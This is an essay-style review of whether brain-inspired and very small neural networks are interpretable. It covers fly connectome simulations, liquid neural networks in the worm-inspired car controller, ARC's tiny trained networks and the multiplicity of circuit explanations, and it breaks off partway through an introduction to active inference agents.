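Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took a simpler approach to a much larger part of the fly. They simulated 127,400 neurons with the same basic properties and did no training. Each neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting level, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches a threshold. A spike from another neuron changes the voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on which chemical the sending neuron probably releases. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

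Activating the simulated neurons that sense sugar caused MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, to fire in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

To test the model on new cases, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its feeding tube, and 10 did. It had predicted no response for the other 95, but four of them also made the fly lift it. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, though predicting no response every time would have been right for 87%. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding this screen, in which most types were easy to predict because they caused no response, the figure was 84%.

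Some of the correct predictions were not obvious. Earlier work had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on sugar, but not when the sugar was strong, and both predictions held in live flies. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. Recordings confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, although a person reading the wiring diagram would expect both groups to activate it. When Shiu and colleagues silenced three inhibitory neurons in the simulation, the second group did activate the cell, so those neurons may account for the difference.

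The fly model starts with every neuron silent, so it cannot show the effect of inhibiting a neuron that is normally active. It also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly wherever such signals matter and cite the worm results as a warning. The fly model may have done better than the worm simulation partly because its task was easier. It mostly had to predict whether a neuron or muscle would respond, and the routes from sensor to muscle were fairly short, whereas the worm simulation had to predict the size of every response.

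### How far wiring constrains activity

Researchers have since tried to establish more generally how much a wiring diagram determines a network's activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher". The two had the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, just as a modeller may know an animal's wiring but not those properties. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. However, according to the abstract of a talk by Beiran on the seminar site World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and theory can indicate which neurons to record.

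Modellers often compare a network that has an animal's real wiring with one that has scrambled wiring, and conclude that the wiring's structure matters if the real version does better. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that they often adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the scrambled version, which puts it at a disadvantage.

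Some claims held up in fairer tests. Flies have a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing, even in darkness. In Liu's simulations, the real wiring maintained this patch in 42% of 400 settings, while two thoroughly rewired versions never did. A claim about the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment, failed. Memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring of the mushroom body's output than with a scrambled version when Liu tuned each separately, but 0.09 lower when he allowed only settings consistent with other evidence about the cells. The result depended on the share of active cells that belong to a particular subtype. Imaging suggests this share is about 44%, and near that value the model with real wiring almost never learned. Liu concludes that the model is missing something, since real flies do learn.

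Liu also tested the trained networks of Lappalainen and colleagues by reversing their wiring in space. This is equivalent to turning the eye upside down, so a network with suitably adjusted settings can do the task almost as well as the original. With the original settings, however, all 50 networks did worse on the reversed wiring than on wiring with its spatial pattern destroyed. Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, but its point about tuning applies to any claim that a biological design outperforms an ordinary one. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) found a similar bias. The fly's wiring had an early advantage, which disappeared when all networks started from the same random settings and the rewired version kept each neuron's number of connections. However, that study ran for only five or ten training steps.

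### Missing measurements or difficult organisation

The more hopeful reading of this evidence for brain-like AI is that animals are opaque mainly because biologists cannot measure enough. The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show whether connections excite or inhibit, how strong they are, or which signals travel outside the wiring. In a model of the fly, a few extra recordings can resolve much of the uncertainty. An artificial copy, such as a network wired after the worm, would have none of these gaps.

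The other reading is that the organisation itself is hard to understand, even when everything has been measured. The crab simulations are good evidence for this. Prinz and colleagues knew every property of their three-cell circuits, yet in many circuits, they found that these properties gave "no immediately obvious explanation" of the rhythm. The fly models were also completely open to inspection, but both teams still needed post-hoc analysis to understand them. Lappalainen and colleagues had to sort networks into groups and trace the currents flowing into T4, and Shiu and colleagues had to silence simulated neurons one at a time.

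Post-hoc analysis worked rather well in the fly. In the best group of networks, Lappalainen and colleagues could explain how T4 detects motion: excitation arrives quickly and inhibition arrives late from one side, so movement in one direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. The analysis was easier partly because the fly's visual system repeats the same circuit in every column, so a person who understands one column understands most of the rest. Ordinary image-recognition networks also repeat the same small circuit across a picture, so a designer does not need to copy a fly to get this benefit. The division into cell types also matters. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged the types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups, the predictions became about as poor as those of networks with random settings. The researchers also knew what to look for from decades of experiments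 on T4.

Sparse wiring is another feature of brains that seems to help. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained copies that had the same connections as the original but had to learn their strengths. With 10% of the possible connections present, the median correlation between the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copies was 0.85. With 80% present, it was 0.38. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. Sparsity therefore helped mainly by making up for missing measurements. Engineers already know these strengths in AI systems, so this advantage does not carry over.

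The worm's wiring predicts its activity badly, probably largely because measurements are missing. An artificial copy would avoid that problem but still have the one found in the crab, because training can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. The 50 fly networks had identical wiring and nearly identical scores, yet some detected motion in the wrong direction. An engineer who has explained one brain-like network would have to check whether the explanation holds for the next one trained on the same task.

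## The nineteen-neuron liquid network that steers a car

The liquid network that steers a car is an attempt to make AI more readable by modeling it on the worm's nervous system. Its 19 neurons are arranged loosely like the worm's, and its designers know the strength of every connection. In IST Austria's announcement, the developers claimed they could identify every cell's role, and one of them, Ramin Hasani, named interpretability and robustness as the model's two major advantages. The evidence for interpretability is weaker than these claims suggest, mainly because nearly all of the system's parameters lie outside the 19 neurons.

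### How a liquid neuron changes speed

A liquid neuron has a state, x, which changes continuously according to the equation

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes. The fixed time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly the state fades when there is no input. Input pulls the state towards the value A with strength f, which depends on what the neuron is receiving at that moment.

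The speed of the response depends on the number that multiplies x, 1/τ + f. Its inverse, τ/(1 + τf), is the effective time constant, the time the state takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its settling value if f stays constant. If τ is 1 second and f = 0, the effective time constant is also 1 second, and the state decays towards zero. If the input raises f to 4 per second, the effective time constant falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 seconds, so the neuron responds five times as fast. The settling value also changes. Setting dx/dt to zero gives x = fA/(1/τ + f), which is 0.8A in this case. A stronger input therefore makes the neuron respond faster and settle closer to A.

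The equation comes from a standard model of the chemical synapse, in which the sending neuron releases a substance that opens channels in the receiving neuron. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, write the resulting current as g × S(ay + b) × (e − x), where y is the sender's state. S represents the probability that the channels are open, and a and b determine how that probability depends on y. The synapse has a maximum strength of g and pulls the receiver towards the value e. In the equation above, f corresponds to g × S, and A corresponds to e. A neuron with several synapses adds up their currents.

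Electrical synapses have a simpler current, g × (y − x), so the receiver follows the sender at a speed that does not depend on the input. Farsang and colleagues show that networks of these synapses are equivalent to an older design, the continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), in which every neuron has a fixed time constant.

A person can give each number in a liquid synapse a meaning, such as the synapse's strength or the value towards which it pulls the receiving neuron. In Lipton's terms, a single synapse is decomposable. But the equation doesn't show what the sending neuron's state represents, and without knowing that, a person can only say that when one unknown quantity rises, another rises too.

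### From a worm's reflex to four layers

The first of these controllers, described in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), copied the circuit that makes the worm retreat from a tap. It was trained to balance a pendulum, drive a car up a hill in simulation and park a rover. The paper describes the result as "interpretable at the cell level". In the pendulum task, for example, the neurons AVM, AVD, AVA and REV kept the pendulum from falling to the left, while PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD controlled the other side. AVA and AVB are command neurons in the worm, and they had the same role in the controller, passing the decision on to the motor neurons. This is a good example of how biology could help, because the engineers knew from the biologists' labels where to look.

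The developers also studied how the neurons' speeds changed. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) reports that PVC and AVA varied their time constants much more than the other cells during parking, and that AVB and the neuron for turning left were active together in left turns. It calls the neurons' contributions "qualitatively explainable", which is a modest claim, since knowing that a cell is active in left turns doesn't tell us what the robot would do if the cell failed.

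Engineers then moved away from the worm's exact wiring. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2019) built layers from small patterns of connection between pairs of neurons. This work led to the neural circuit policy, in which sensory neurons pass input to interneurons. The interneurons send signals to command neurons, which drive the motor neurons. Command neurons also connect to one another, so they can hold information over time. Most possible connections are missing. The 19-neuron version that Farsang and colleagues describe has 12 interneurons, six command neurons and one motor neuron.

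These names are less informative than AVA and AVB were. An engineer could call a cell a command neuron before training, based on its place in the wiring, but would have to find out after training what it does.

### What the 19 neurons receive

The driving system appeared the following year, in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020). A convolutional network, an ordinary deep network for images, reduces each camera frame to 32 numerical features. The 19 control neurons turn these features into a steering command through 253 synapses. Both parts were trained together on recordings of human driving.

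Lechner and colleagues tested the system in a real car on a private track, where the roads were narrower than public ones and had no lane markings. They compared it with a convolutional network that had no memory of earlier frames and with two 64-neuron recurrent networks, a CT-RNN and an LSTM. The LSTM is a widely used recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. The team also added increasing amounts of random noise to the camera images. The LSTM made the smallest errors on recorded driving but did not drive properly with this noise.

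According to AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), the system has 75,000 trainable parameters, while other driving systems often have millions. Few of the 75,000 belong to the 19-neuron network. In the liquid networks that Farsang and colleagues built, the count works out to four parameters per synapse and three per neuron. At that rate, the original network's 253 synapses and 19 neurons would have 1,069 parameters, or about 1.4% of the total. The other 98% or more would be in the ordinary deep network that processes the image.

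Much of the difficulty of driving by camera is in interpreting the image. Suppose the car swerves because the convolutional network has mistaken a shadow for the edge of the road. An engineer who understood all 19 control neurons perfectly could trace how a rise in feature 14 made the car swerve, but could not explain why feature 14 rose, since nobody chose what the 32 features would represent. The claim that developers can identify the role of every cell applies only to the control neurons.

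### Attention maps

Lechner's team used attention maps, a kind of saliency map, to examine the convolutional part. Hasani told AIhub that the networks focused on the kerb and the horizon, a behaviour he called "unique among artificial intelligence systems".

The maps in the later comparisons come from VisualBackprop, which takes the activity patterns in the convolutional network's deepest layer and traces them back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Farsang and colleagues explain that the method assumes the deepest layer holds the most relevant information. The 19 control neurons play no part in this calculation. Scrambling their connections after training would presumably send the car off the road, but the map for any given frame would not change. The maps can therefore show what the convolutional network emphasises, but they cannot explain a steering decision.

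The maps may reflect little of what the convolutional network learned. The edge of the road and the horizon are often the sharpest boundaries in a picture taken from a car, so a simple edge detector would mark them too. A standard check is to replace the trained weights with random ones. If the map still marks the edge of the road, it depends more on the picture and the network's design than on training. Farsang and colleagues do not report this check.

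Even a map that passed this test would not show how the network uses the features it detects. A network that steers away from the kerb and one that steers into it both need to locate the kerb, so their maps could look the same.

The claim that the behaviour is unique has not held up well either. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compared nine kinds of recurrent network, each connected to a convolutional network of the same design. In summer, several ordinary networks also attended mostly to the road, although the LSTM attended to irrelevant parts of the picture too. In winter, the ordinary gated networks highlighted irrelevant areas, while the most brain-like ones followed the edge of the road. Farsang and colleagues had earlier found that sparse wiring gave more focused maps than full wiring. The control neurons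 can influence the maps because the error signal passes through them to the convolutional network during training. These differences favour the brain-inspired designs, but they concern which image features a network learns to use.

Another piece of evidence is that the maps stay stable when the image is noisy. Researchers measure this with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Farsang and colleagues found that the liquid network with worm-like wiring had the most stable maps of the five networks tested. Stability is useful in a car, but it doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a method that drew the same map for every image would also score 1.

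### Separating the neuron, the wiring and the size

The 2020 comparison could not show what made the liquid network easier to read, if it was easier, because the network differed from the CT-RNN in its synapses, wiring and number of neurons. The comparison with the LSTM has a similar problem. Lechner and colleagues plotted the activity of 64 LSTM cells next to that of 13 liquid cells to show that the liquid network's activity was more concise, but 13 plots would probably look tidier than 64 whatever the type of network.

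Farsang and colleagues, who include four of the original developers, separated some of these factors. They trained five kinds of network to keep a car in its lane and tested them in a simulator that generates new views from recorded drives. They measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the curve of the road, ignoring whether the relationship was positive or negative, and averaged the results over all neurons. They treat a high average as a sign of interpretability. They also counted how often the car left the road in 125 runs per season. The crash figures below are for the highest level of noise.

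| Synapses | Wiring | Neurons | Parameters | Correlation with road (summer / winter) | Crashes (summer / winter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical (liquid) | Worm-like | 19 | 1,833 | 0.662 / 0.636 | 11% / 1% |
| Chemical (liquid) | All-to-all | 19 | 6,365 | 0.661 / 0.698 | 18% / 2% |
| Electrical | Worm-like | 19 | 482 | 0.649 / 0.630 | 20% / 8% |
| Electrical | Worm-like | 64 | 1,828 | 0.568 / 0.524 | 5% / 3% |
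| Electrical | All-to-all | 64 | 8,320 | 0.395 / 0.321 | 68% / 25% |

The 2020 paper compared the designs in the first and last rows, which differ a great deal. But the rows in between suggest that either liquid neurons or worm-like wiring is enough on its own. With worm-like wiring and 19 neurons, replacing the liquid synapses with electrical ones barely changes the correlation, even though the electrical network has only about a quarter of the parameters. The liquid network also does just as well without worm-like wiring, when every neuron connects to every other.

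In the worm-like electrical networks, increasing the size from 19 neurons to 64 lowered the average correlation from 0.649 to 0.568 in summer and from 0.630 to 0.524 in winter. But the larger network crashed less often than the smaller one in both seasons, and less often than the liquid networks in summer. Correlations also varied a lot between neurons within each network, with standard deviations of around 0.3, so small differences between the averages mean little.

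In Farsang and Grosu's 2026 comparison, all nine networks had 19 neurons and all-to-all wiring. The LSTM, two other gated networks and the CT-RNN had average correlations between 0.38 and 0.45 in summer, while the original liquid network had 0.67. Two newer designs, in which the input also changes how much current it takes to alter a neuron's state, had 0.65. This is the best evidence that the liquid neuron adds something beyond small size, although networks of the newer liquid design have more parameters than ordinary ones with the same number of neurons.

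The same experiment also tested biological plausibility more directly. Farsang and Grosu built two versions of a network with electrical synapses. In the plausible version, all of a neuron's outgoing synapses behaved alike. In the other, which they describe as biologically implausible and included only for comparison, each synapse had its own response curve. The implausible version had a slightly lower correlation in summer (0.462 against 0.477) but a higher one in winter (0.533 against 0.428). For networks with chemical synapses, separate response curves are the plausible choice, and they helped in winter there too. The winter gains apparently came from the extra flexibility, whether or not real synapses have it.

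Farsang and Grosu also tried adding neurons to the networks with fewer parameters, to match the parameter count of their largest design. To their surprise, this made those networks less interpretable. They think that a network with few neurons has to make each one represent something meaningful, so they kept every network at 19. That is a sensible choice for a demonstration, but the result makes it less likely that larger networks will stay interpretable. *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies* similarly attributes the interpretability of its drone controller to the small number of neurons.

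### Does following the road make a neuron readable?

The correlation probably does not measure interpretability at all. The network outputs a steering command, which follows the road whenever the car drives well, so any neuron that copies the command will correlate strongly with the road. If all 19 neurons copied it, the network would score close to 1, but an engineer would learn nothing about how the network arrived at the command. A neuron with a distinct and useful job, such as detecting glare, would lower the average correlation.

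Jonas and Kording met this problem with tuning curves on the microprocessor, where a transistor could track the brightness of the screen without controlling it. Changing a neuron's activity can test whether it controls the steering. If a command neuron controls left turns, forcing it to its left-turn value on a straight road should steer the car left, and an engineer should be able to predict roughly how sharply. Neither Farsang and colleagues nor Farsang and Grosu report silencing or forcing individual neurons.

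The developers are well able to run such experiments. Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), presents the liquid network, and half of it is about interpreting ordinary recurrent networks after training. Its method describes how each neuron responds and uses ablation to relate those responses to the network's accuracy.

### A decision tree for every neuron

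Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) offer a more careful measure in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, which tests whether each neuron in a small controller has its own function. They recorded each neuron's activity along with facts about the world, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane and the direction it was pointing. They then trained a decision tree to predict the activity from those facts. Each route through the tree is a rule that a person can read, such as "the car is right of centre and pointing left". A second model inferred from the neuron's activity which rule applied.

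Wang and colleagues used these rules to score six kinds of network on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a simulated two-legged animal run, and driving. One score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative neuron carries about a behaviour than the second most informative one does. If every neuron copied the steering command, the gap would be close to zero. That network would score close to the maximum on Farsang and colleagues' measure, so the two measures can favour opposite kinds of network.

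The neural circuit policy did well on this stricter measure. In the driving task its gap was 0.39, almost twice that of the second-placed LSTM, at 0.20. In the running task its explanations were also the shortest, averaging 3.9 rules per neuron, compared with at least 5.6 for the other networks. Some of its neurons had recognisable functions: one followed the phases of the running gait, and another was most active when the animal was about to trip.

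The neural circuit policy's lead was smaller on other scores in the driving task. A GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM that is not especially biologically plausible, needed 3.9 rules per neuron against the policy's 4.1, and its rules were slightly shorter. The networks had similar numbers of cells, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in 2020. But Wang and colleagues analysed the whole recurrent state of the LSTM and GRU and only the command neurons of the neural circuit policy, so any confusing behaviour in the policy's interneurons would not have counted against it.

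The closed-form network, another of the six, is derived from the liquid neuron. It had the longest explanations in the driving task, at 5.5 rules per neuron, and a gap of only 0.14. This result and the neural circuit policy's success suggest that the layered, sparse wiring helps more than the liquid neuron does. It also means that a system can be called liquid and use most of the same mathematics without being any easier to interpret.

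Wang and colleagues took their measures of explanation size from earlier research, which had found that people respond faster to shorter explanations and are more satisfied with them. They did not test whether people could use these rules to predict what a controller would do next. They also acknowledge that someone has to choose in advance which facts the tree may use. If a neuron responds to something outside that list, the tree will describe it as the closest fact on the list. The whole procedure is also post hoc. Wang and colleagues considered it tedious and inefficient to read a neuron's role directly from its activity, even in networks this small, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the liquid network is explainable by design.

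### Liquid AI's language models

A computer has to solve the liquid neuron's equation numerically, in many small steps, for every neuron. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* that this had significantly slowed down scaling to larger models. They introduced the closed-form network, which replaces the step-by-step solution with a formula that gives the neuron's state directly.

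Hasani, Lechner and two of their co-developers later founded Liquid AI, a company that makes language models. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of these models that resembles the worm's nervous system much less than the nineteen-neuron network does. Most of the layers are gated short convolutions. A short convolution combines the numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) with those of a few neighbouring tokens. The gates multiply the signal by factors that depend on the input. The remaining layers, six of the 16 in the version with 1.2 billion parameters, use attention, as other large language models do.

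The only obvious trace of the liquid neuron in this design is that the input controls how strongly a signal passes through. The layers have no continuously changing state and no time constants, and nothing in them corresponds to the worm's interneurons and command neurons. Liquid AI found this design through an automated search that tested candidates on real hardware. The *LFM2 Technical Report* justifies it as the best trade-off between quality, speed and memory, and says adding more elaborate components brought no further benefit.

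Even the smallest of these models has 350 million parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as the entire driving system, including its convolutional network. Nobody could plot each neuron's activity next to a road and look for patterns by eye in a model that size. If the developers' 2020 claim about larger deep learning models is right, the company's language models cannot be as interpretable as the driving network.

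## Tiny trained networks that nobody has fully explained

If the liquid network is easier to read because it is small, ordinary networks of a similar size should be readable too. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what networks will do from their weights, released a collection of very small networks that are not presented as biologically plausible. *AlgZoo* describes these models, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are all trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432, fewer than half as many as the liquid driving network's 19 control neurons have, and ARC has not managed to explain it fully.

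### Finding the second-largest number

The models ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers, one at a time, and give the position of the second largest. For 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the right answer is the third position. The models are recurrent networks, so their neurons hold values that change with each new number. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and the neurons' previous values, and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. After the last number, another set of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the model's answer.

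The simplest version has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. After analysing a trained network of this kind, ARC could write a perfect version by hand. Suppose its input is 3 and then 5. Neuron A receives each number as it is, and neuron B receives it with the sign reversed. A neuron outputs 0 if its total is negative, so after the first number A holds 3 and B holds 0. When the 5 arrives, each neuron subtracts its own old value and adds the other's. A's total is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2. B's total is −5 − 0 + 3 = −2, so B outputs 0. The score for the first position is A − B = 2, and the score for the second is B − A = −2, so the network chooses the first position, where the 3 was.

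In general, A ends up holding the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and B the amount by which the first exceeds the second. Anyone who knows this can predict the answer for any pair, and also that forcing A to zero at the end will leave the scores tied whenever the first number is smaller.

The trained version has ten parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC can also explain the mistakes. For some pairs, the network in effect multiplies the two numbers by slightly different amounts before comparing them, so it errs only when they are almost equal. The multipliers differ by about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. If each pair is plotted as a point on a plane, the mistakes lie in thin slivers between the network's dividing line and the correct one. These slivers take up about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of a circle around the origin, or roughly 1 in 13,000.

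### ARC's standard for an explanation

For ARC, an explanation of a network is an estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its weights. ARC compares this estimate with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the mistakes. A good estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, an estimate that took a handful of operations was about as accurate as one from tens of thousands of samples.

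Sampling can measure a network's accuracy but doesn't explain it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that it always outputs 1. Someone using a deductive method could count only those hundred inputs, unless they found something in the network's structure that would make it output 1 on others too.

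Full understanding in ARC's sense is harder still. ARC measures the total "surprise" in an explanation in bits, and every fact about the weights that the analyst had to check and could not have expected adds to it. The total should not exceed the bits of selection that went into finding the weights. For the ten-parameter network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights added 14 bits. Comparing the multipliers added another 4 bits for some kinds of input and about 22 for the kinds where the multipliers nearly match. ARC thinks the total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied.

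This rule prevents an analyst from passing off a long list of special cases as an explanation. ARC explained the ten-parameter network more or less case by case, but the number of cases grows exponentially as a network processes more steps, so the list would soon contain far more information than the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to shorten the list of cases, and its estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that this counts as full understanding, but the analysis let it build a better version by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

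The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It comes close to meeting Lipton's standard of simulatability, since working through one input by hand takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications. A person could do that in a few days and still not understand why the answer was right.

ARC worked out what some of the neurons do. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. One holds the largest number before the latest arrived, and the other holds how much the latest exceeds it. A third holds how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. A fourth does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, and a fifth ignores the one before that.

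If the list begins 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, the third neuron holds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which shows that 0.5 is not the largest number so far. The fourth neuron leaves out the 0.9 and holds 0, which shows that 0.5 is the largest of the remaining numbers. Together, these values show that 0.5 is the second largest so far. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

But this does not show that the trained network works the same way. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its own design. Its descriptions are approximate, and the errors are more serious for more complicated neurons. ARC therefore could not use its partial understanding to produce an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

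Readers who took up the problem got somewhat further. One found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons but had not looked at ten others. Another, Keane, silenced neurons and found that almost every one mattered. The network seemed to represent its answer differently depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Keane worked out which neurons were active at each step, which let him replace much of the calculation with linear algebra. However, he needed a different version for every pair of positions the two numbers could occupy, or 90 versions for ten positions. He thought he was getting close to estimating the network's accuracy but was unsure whether he had done what ARC asked.

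ARC has since concentrated on untrained networks with random weights. In a 2026 contest announcement, ARC wrote that designing good methods for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models", and that it hopes to adapt methods for random networks to each step of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on very wide random networks, though ARC says the method breaks down as the networks get deeper. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance that finding good explanations of neural networks is tractable at less than 50-50.

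### Many explanations for one network

ARC had difficulty finding one complete explanation, but when explanations are easy to find, analysts may have too many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logic functions and asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation. Their main example was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and only 18 connections, so the researchers could search for explanations exhaustively.

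There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer yes if only the first check succeeds. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer yes if either check succeeds. An analyst who thinks a network uses the first method would look for a neuron that detects when both inputs are 1, but the second method needs no such neuron.

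Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR on the same network using interchange interventions, which copy internal states from one run into another. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined 159 ways to assign their steps to the network's neurons.

The team also worked in the opposite direction. They first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that matched its activity. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

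A neuron can have more than one label. Suppose it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. An analyst who treats anything above 0.25 as "on" would label it "at least one input is 1", while an analyst who sets the threshold at 0.75 would label it "both inputs are 1".

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In the tests that started from an algorithm, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Measuring a particular crab could at least narrow down the mechanism, but here the analysts already had every weight of the network they were studying.

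These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The intact network may not rely on a circuit that works alone. A network with spare capacity might also contain several working circuits, so two different descriptions could both be true. Spare capacity does seem to matter, because networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But redundancy is a less convincing account of the disagreement when two different algorithms both pass the interchange test. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve the disagreement either.

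ARC's explanation of the ten-parameter network largely avoids this problem because it predicts the network's mistakes directly from the weights. ARC never has to decide which logic gate a neuron represents. The problem arises when analysts translate a network into steps that people find meaningful, which is what most analysts want from an explanation.

### How much understanding is enough

ARC's standard for an explanation may be higher than a safety auditor needs. An auditor may only want to know whether a network uses a particular signal, or what will happen if someone removes it. ARC's partial account of the 432-parameter network is already useful for that, since it gives the approximate values of five neurons for any list of numbers. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar objection to their own results, that an explanation only has to be good enough for prediction and control. If two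 explanations make the same predictions, an auditor can use either, but there is a problem if they disagree about a case that nobody has tested.

Researchers have not settled how complete an explanation of a network should be. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed a programme partly around the debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. ARC takes the ambitious approach because it worries about rare disasters. Suppose a disaster happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million probability. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so an auditor would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate it by testing. An auditor who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one separately, using about three million samples in total. A rough account of a few neurons would be little help with such a failure, but many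 audits involve easier questions.

In another way, ARC's standard is too lenient to count as interpretability, because a network could meet it even if no person understood the network. ARC expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and it wants an algorithm to read the explanation instead.

Some small networks are much better understood than the 432-parameter one. The usual example is a network trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. ARC lists such networks among earlier attempts at full understanding. Mathematicians know the structure of modular addition thoroughly, so an analyst knows what to look for. Even so, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a paper from the research training programme MATS, studied networks trained on a family of operations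 that includes modular addition and found structure that earlier researchers had missed.

Strong claims about such networks can be justified. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reviews a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm a network learned in a constrained mathematical setting. The wording went beyond what the paper's methods could strictly prove, but the review concludes that the evidence was strong. Several groups replicated the findings, and the explanation made specific predictions that could have failed.

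### Few parameters and known jobs

Smaller networks are easier to understand, and ARC's task became much harder as networks grew from 10 parameters to 432. But ARC's hand-built network for lists of ten numbers is more accurate than the trained one even though it is larger, with 22 neurons and room for 726 parameters. It is also far easier to understand, because ARC chose what its neurons do, while nobody knows what most of the trained network's neurons do.

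*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) applies the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, produced networks for 17 tasks, such as reversing the order of three words, without fitting the weights to task data. Each of the best networks then had to be rebuilt from a description of at most 200 words. On the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks gave exact answers and had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Control networks were also exact but had 2,043 times as many, which suggests that the short descriptions captured much of how the originals worked.

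Nobody has a 200-word description of ARC's 432-parameter network that would let someone rebuild it. A designer can give every part of a network a job only if they already know an algorithm for the task. Engineers train networks to recognise cats because they could not write such an algorithm themselves.

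## Active inference agents with explicit world models

Unlike ARC's hand-built network, an active inference agent does not require its designer to know how to solve the task. The designer writes a description of the world the agent will act in, called the generative model, and a general procedure uses it to work out what the agent should do. In the simplest agents, the model is a handful of probability tables, and a person with a calculator can follow every decision. Larger agents learn most of their model from data, and a person can easily read only the parts that a designer named beforehand.

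### A robot at a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a building by a short corridor, which may be blocked, or go round the outside. Its generative model has four parts, which researchers refer to by letter:

- D, the priors, gives the probability of each state of the world before the robot observes anything. Here the corridor is equally likely to be clear or blocked, so each state gets 0.5.
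- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The robot's sensor reports "clear" with probability 0.9 when the corridor is clear and 0.2 when it is blocked.
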